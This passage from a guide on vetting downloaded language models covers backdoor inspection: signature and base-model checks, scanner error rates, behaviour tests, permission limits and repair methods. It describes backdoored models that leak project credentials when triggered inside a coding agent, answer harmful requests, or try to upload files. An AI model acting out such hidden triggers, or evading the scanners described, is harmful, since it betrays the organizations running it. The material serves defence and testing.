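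For a signed model, the inspector checks that the signature belongs to the expected maker. Genuine weights packaged with an altered tokenizer fail this check. Drug makers have to open every container to get similar assurance. If the model is unsigned, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording its integrity as an open risk. Later tests can't close that risk, because they show how a file behaves but don't establish where it came from.

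The inspector also needs to know which base model the download comes from, and the model card may be wrong. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* studied two ways to identify a base model after another company has trained it further and released the result. One calculates an identity score from the weights, and the other compares the models' behaviour. The publisher's name doesn't reveal the base either, because some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which the study included, build on Alibaba's Qwen weights. If the base differs from the one on the card, the inspector should stop and find out why. If it matches, the inspector knows which reference model to use in the fourth step.

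In the third step, the inspector looks for executable code, compares the chat template with the original maker's, and checks GGUF files for data after the weights. If the model is available only as a pickle file, the government guide recommends using a loading option that accepts only weights, and says such protections rarely have significant drawbacks. The organization should build this option into its loading software. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found that developers commonly load models with permissive settings, which make a suspicious file dangerous.

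### Examining the model

Comparing a fine-tune with its base takes less work for an organization that uses only a few base models. An inspector who has trained five clean fine-tunes of one base can reuse them for later downloads built on it, provided the training recipes are similar enough. Drug makers also limit their work by buying from a short list of approved suppliers. If the organization wants a new base model with no trusted relative, it has to rely more on the next two steps and on limiting what the model can do.

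Two scanning tools that work differently are a better choice than two similar ones. Reese and colleagues found that combinations of detectors from several research teams outperformed combinations from a single team. When they tested detectors on backdoors that worked less reliably than those in the official rounds, the median loss in ROC-AUC on question-answering models was less than 0.05. On 12 large language models, however, some detectors that had sorted the official test models perfectly did much worse, in one case little better than guessing. An attacker may be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor if the model handles thousands of requests a day, so the inspector should record how reliable the backdoors were in the tests that produced a scanner's published detection rate.

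The behaviour test needs a written specification, fixed before anyone sees a result, and tasks and tools that match those the model will have in real use. Markovic describes a backdoor that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid in a small open model. When the backdoor was triggered while the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the model handed over the project's credentials. In a test that only asked it questions, the model would have had no credentials to hand over. Inspectors can put fake passwords and customer records in the test system and log every attempt to read or send them.

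The inspector should test the exact version the organization will run, on the same software and hardware, because Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its task performance.

### What a flag or a pass means

Suppose that one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, and that the scanner detects 88% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. The first figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how common such models are. The second is roughly the detection rate of Microsoft's scanner on models with a fixed planted answer. The third is more cautious than that scanner's record of no false alarms, which came from only 13 clean models. Out of 100,000 models, the scanner would give these results:

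| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All | 5,083 | 94,917 | 100,000 |

The same calculation as a formula, with b for the share of backdoored models, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, is

P(backdoor | flag) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is 88/5,083, or about 1.7%. For a model that passes, it is 12/94,917, or about 1 in 7,900.

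A flag raises the probability of a backdoor 17-fold, but about 98% of flagged models are still clean. If the scanner gives a candidate trigger, the inspector can run the model with and without it. A planted answer that appears only with the trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor. If the scanner gives only a score, the inspector can use a second scanner. If the second scanner had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a model that both flagged would have a 24% chance of containing a backdoor. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because the same harmless oddity can cause both scanners to flag a clean model.

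The 1 in 7,900 figure applies only to backdoors like those used to measure the 88% detection rate. For a kind the scanner can't detect, the probability after a pass is still 1 in 1,000. A scanner that works well on some backdoors can do poorly on others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a detector that had performed well on backdoors that undo a model's safety training. At a 5% false positive rate, BEAT had a low detection rate on a backdoor hidden in the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

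If the scanner can't detect half of the backdoors in circulation, a model that passes has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of containing one. Raising the detection rate for the other half from 88% to 99% would only improve this to about 1 in 2,000. The organization would gain more from a test that finds some of the backdoors the scanner can't, or from limiting the damage a backdoor can do.

### Rejecting a model or restricting its use

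Rejecting a doubtful model often causes little disruption, because the organization can choose another one or use an earlier version it has already approved. A 1.7% chance of a backdoor may justify rejection if a replacement does the job equally well. The inspector should add the rejected file's hash to a blocklist so that a colleague doesn't download the same file later.

If the model is hard to replace, the organization can accept it for less dangerous work, much as a factory may use steel of doubtful quality for a part that carries no load. The government guide recommends giving software only the permissions it needs. A model that summarizes public documents doesn't need access to the internet, passwords or the company's payment system. The model Cohere tested tried to upload a file, but its sandbox had no outside connection. Such a restriction works whether the unwanted action comes from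 a backdoor, an attacker's instructions in a document or an ordinary mistake.

Some jobs require the model to change important things. For these, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on writing software with AI, suggests that an agent submit each proposed change with evidence that it meets the security rules, and that a separate checker verify the evidence before the change takes effect. The paper makes this suggestion for changes to access controls and to the systems that build and release software. The checker shouldn't run on the suspect model or a close relative, since it could have the same backdoor.

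Restrictions are less useful when the model's answers cause the harm themselves. A model needs no special permissions to quietly favour one supplier's products or insert a subtle security flaw into code. The organization then has to review the answers or keep the model away from that kind of work. It can also monitor inputs and outputs, which the government guide recommends partly to notice signs of a backdoor. Monitoring may catch a backdoor only after it has taken effect, so it works best where people can still undo the damage.

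### Trying to remove the backdoor

Repair is the least certain choice. An organization can delete a corrupted database record or restore an older copy, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that model weights can't be checked entry by entry or rolled back to a clean state. Two studies from 2026 nevertheless report large reductions.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, 2026) took an approach like that of Huang and colleagues. They used 200 harmful requests to plant a dummy backdoor, then trained it out. The unknown backdoors already in the models responded to a random string, Shakespearean language or a particular sentence structure. These backdoors made three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer 55% to 93% of harmful requests before treatment and 0% to 7% afterwards.

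The method seems to work because backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues compared the directions of the changes that different triggers caused, using a score where 1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

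A dummy backdoor that made the model insult its user didn't reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests, so the recipient has to know what the backdoor is for. The recipient could plant several dummies with different purposes, but this would take more work and might damage the model. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test their method against attackers who had prepared for it. On Mistral, one of the three models, the method lowered the average helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

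Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, weakened the neurons that a backdoor depends on. They searched for strings that made the model answer harmful requests, then looked for neurons that were much more active with those strings than without them. They reduced the weights of these neurons, about 0.1% of the total, to a hundredth of their original size. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 3%, with results ranging from almost zero on Qwen3-8B to 9% on Llama 2. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance. The method assumes that the backdoor's purpose is to make the model answer harmful requests, so it doesn't cover one that steals passwords.

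Both studies also tested simpler treatments, and the table shows how often the backdoor still worked afterwards. The first column of results gives the range over three backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Treatment | Iwahana and colleagues | Li and colleagues, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78–93% | 65% |
| Further training on safe answers | 24–88% | 23% |
| Ordinary pruning (removing some weights) | 71–92% | 30% |
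| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 69–88% | 52% |
| The study's own method | 1–7% | 3% |

The government guide calls pruning, compression and fine-tuning "effective" ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes, but limits this claim to some attacks. The figures above give little support for using these methods against backdoors. The methods may work better against malicious programs hidden in the weights, which the guide also covers, because a small change to the weights can corrupt such a program.

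The two better methods may fail on backdoors that the methods' developers didn't test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested two other repair methods, Safe LoRA and Antidote, on the backdoor in the embedding layer. Neither reliably removed it, and the paper concludes that the success of a repair depends strongly on where in the weights the backdoor is. Markovic reports that researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor through small changes to a model's built-in memory.

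Small test sets are another reason for caution. Iwahana and colleagues measured the backdoor's success on 99 harmful requests, so even a result of zero is compatible with a backdoor that still works 3% of the time. A repaired model also has different weights, so the maker's signature no longer covers it. It should go back to the fourth step as a new item, with no more permissions than a doubtful model would get.

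### Keeping a copy and inspecting again

Once the organization accepts a model, it should store the exact files, the software versions, the test prompts and the results. The original may change or disappear from the repository, and with a stored copy, inspectors can still use a new scanner on the model that the organization has been running. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, so storage costs little compared with inspection.

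The government guide recommends a register of models that the organization has verified, tested and approved. The register should also record where each approved version is in use, so that the organization knows which systems to switch off if somebody discovers a backdoor. The thousands of vulnerable models still in use suggest that public warnings don't reach the people who need them, or that those people don't act on them.

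Re-inspection should depend on what has changed:

- If only the chat template is different, the inspector repeats the file check and a smaller behaviour test. The attackers in the Mir2k campaign rewrote their templates some time after uploading the models.
- New weights, a new adapter or a different degree of compression require every step.
- New permissions leave the files as they were, but the organization has to repeat the behaviour test and the decision, because the same hidden behaviour could now do more harm.

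Some tests should also run on a fixed schedule when nothing has changed, because inspection methods improve.

### Sharing the work

If 1,000 organizations each spent 32 person-hours auditing the same file, as Taylor's team did for each model in its first phase, they would spend 32,000 person-hours in total. They could instead pay one inspector to audit it much more thoroughly, then each check that their copy's hash matches that of the audited file. Repositories and cloud companies already do some shared inspection. NVIDIA says it audits the code and weights of models it distributes in its own packages. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft checks prominent models in its catalogue for malicious code, backdoors and tampering. Microsoft adds that no scan can detect every malicious action, and leaves customers to decide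 which suppliers to trust.

Distributors aren't fully independent inspectors, because they want their catalogues to be attractive. A single inspector's mistake would also reach every customer at once. Organizations can reduce this second risk by each using a different method. One could compare the weights with the base model's, another could run trigger scanners, and a third could conduct a long audit, with all three publishing their results against the same hash. They would also need to inspect the compressed copies that most people run.

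A shared inspector can do most of the third, fourth and fifth steps, but each recipient still has to hold the download, compare the hash and test the model in its own use. A hospital and a bank, for example, may accept the same files but need quite different behaviour tests. Each recipient must also make its own decision about whether to accept the model, since only it knows what the model will be able to do in that use.

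### Stricter and lighter inspection

The military switching rules don't suit model suppliers as they stand, but the stricter half transfers well. An organization could use three levels:

| Level | When it applies | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened | Unknown uploader, no signature, or a recent unexplained failure | Every step, two kinds of scanner, and restricted use after a pass |
| Normal | Identified supplier with a valid signature | Every step, with in-depth audits of some models chosen at random |
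| Reduced | Small update to an approved model from the same supplier | Identity, files, comparison with the approved version and behaviour in use, with the same random audits |

One unexplained failure is enough to tighten inspection, whereas the military rules require two failures in five lots. The threshold is lower because suppliers deliver few models, and one bad model may affect everything an organization does with it. The supplier returns to normal inspection after it has explained the failure and its later releases have passed.

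Reduced inspection depends on the size of the update, not the number of past successes. The inspector uses the approved version as the reference model and can concentrate on what the supplier has added. Reduced inspection ends when the base model or the owner of the account changes, just as drug makers have to evaluate a new source of a critical material. The random audits continue because the approved version may itself have a backdoor.

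The supplier's identity also affects how to interpret a scan. Suppose one in 50 models from unknown uploaders has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 in the wider group. With the same scanner, a flagged model from an unknown uploader would have a 26% chance of having a backdoor, and a passed one would have about a 1 in 390 chance. That is 20 times the risk of a passed model from the wider group, so it makes sense to restrict the passed model's use.

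An organization that receives 40 models a year and audits one in ten would spend about 128 person-hours a year on audits, at 32 hours each. If such an audit found a backdoor half the time, the organization would have only a 5% chance of catching a dishonest supplier. If 20 customers chose their audits separately and shared their findings, the chance that at least one would catch the supplier would rise to 64%, assuming their audits succeeded or failed independently. The chance would be lower if they all used the same tools, because a backdoor that escaped one audit would probably escape the others too.
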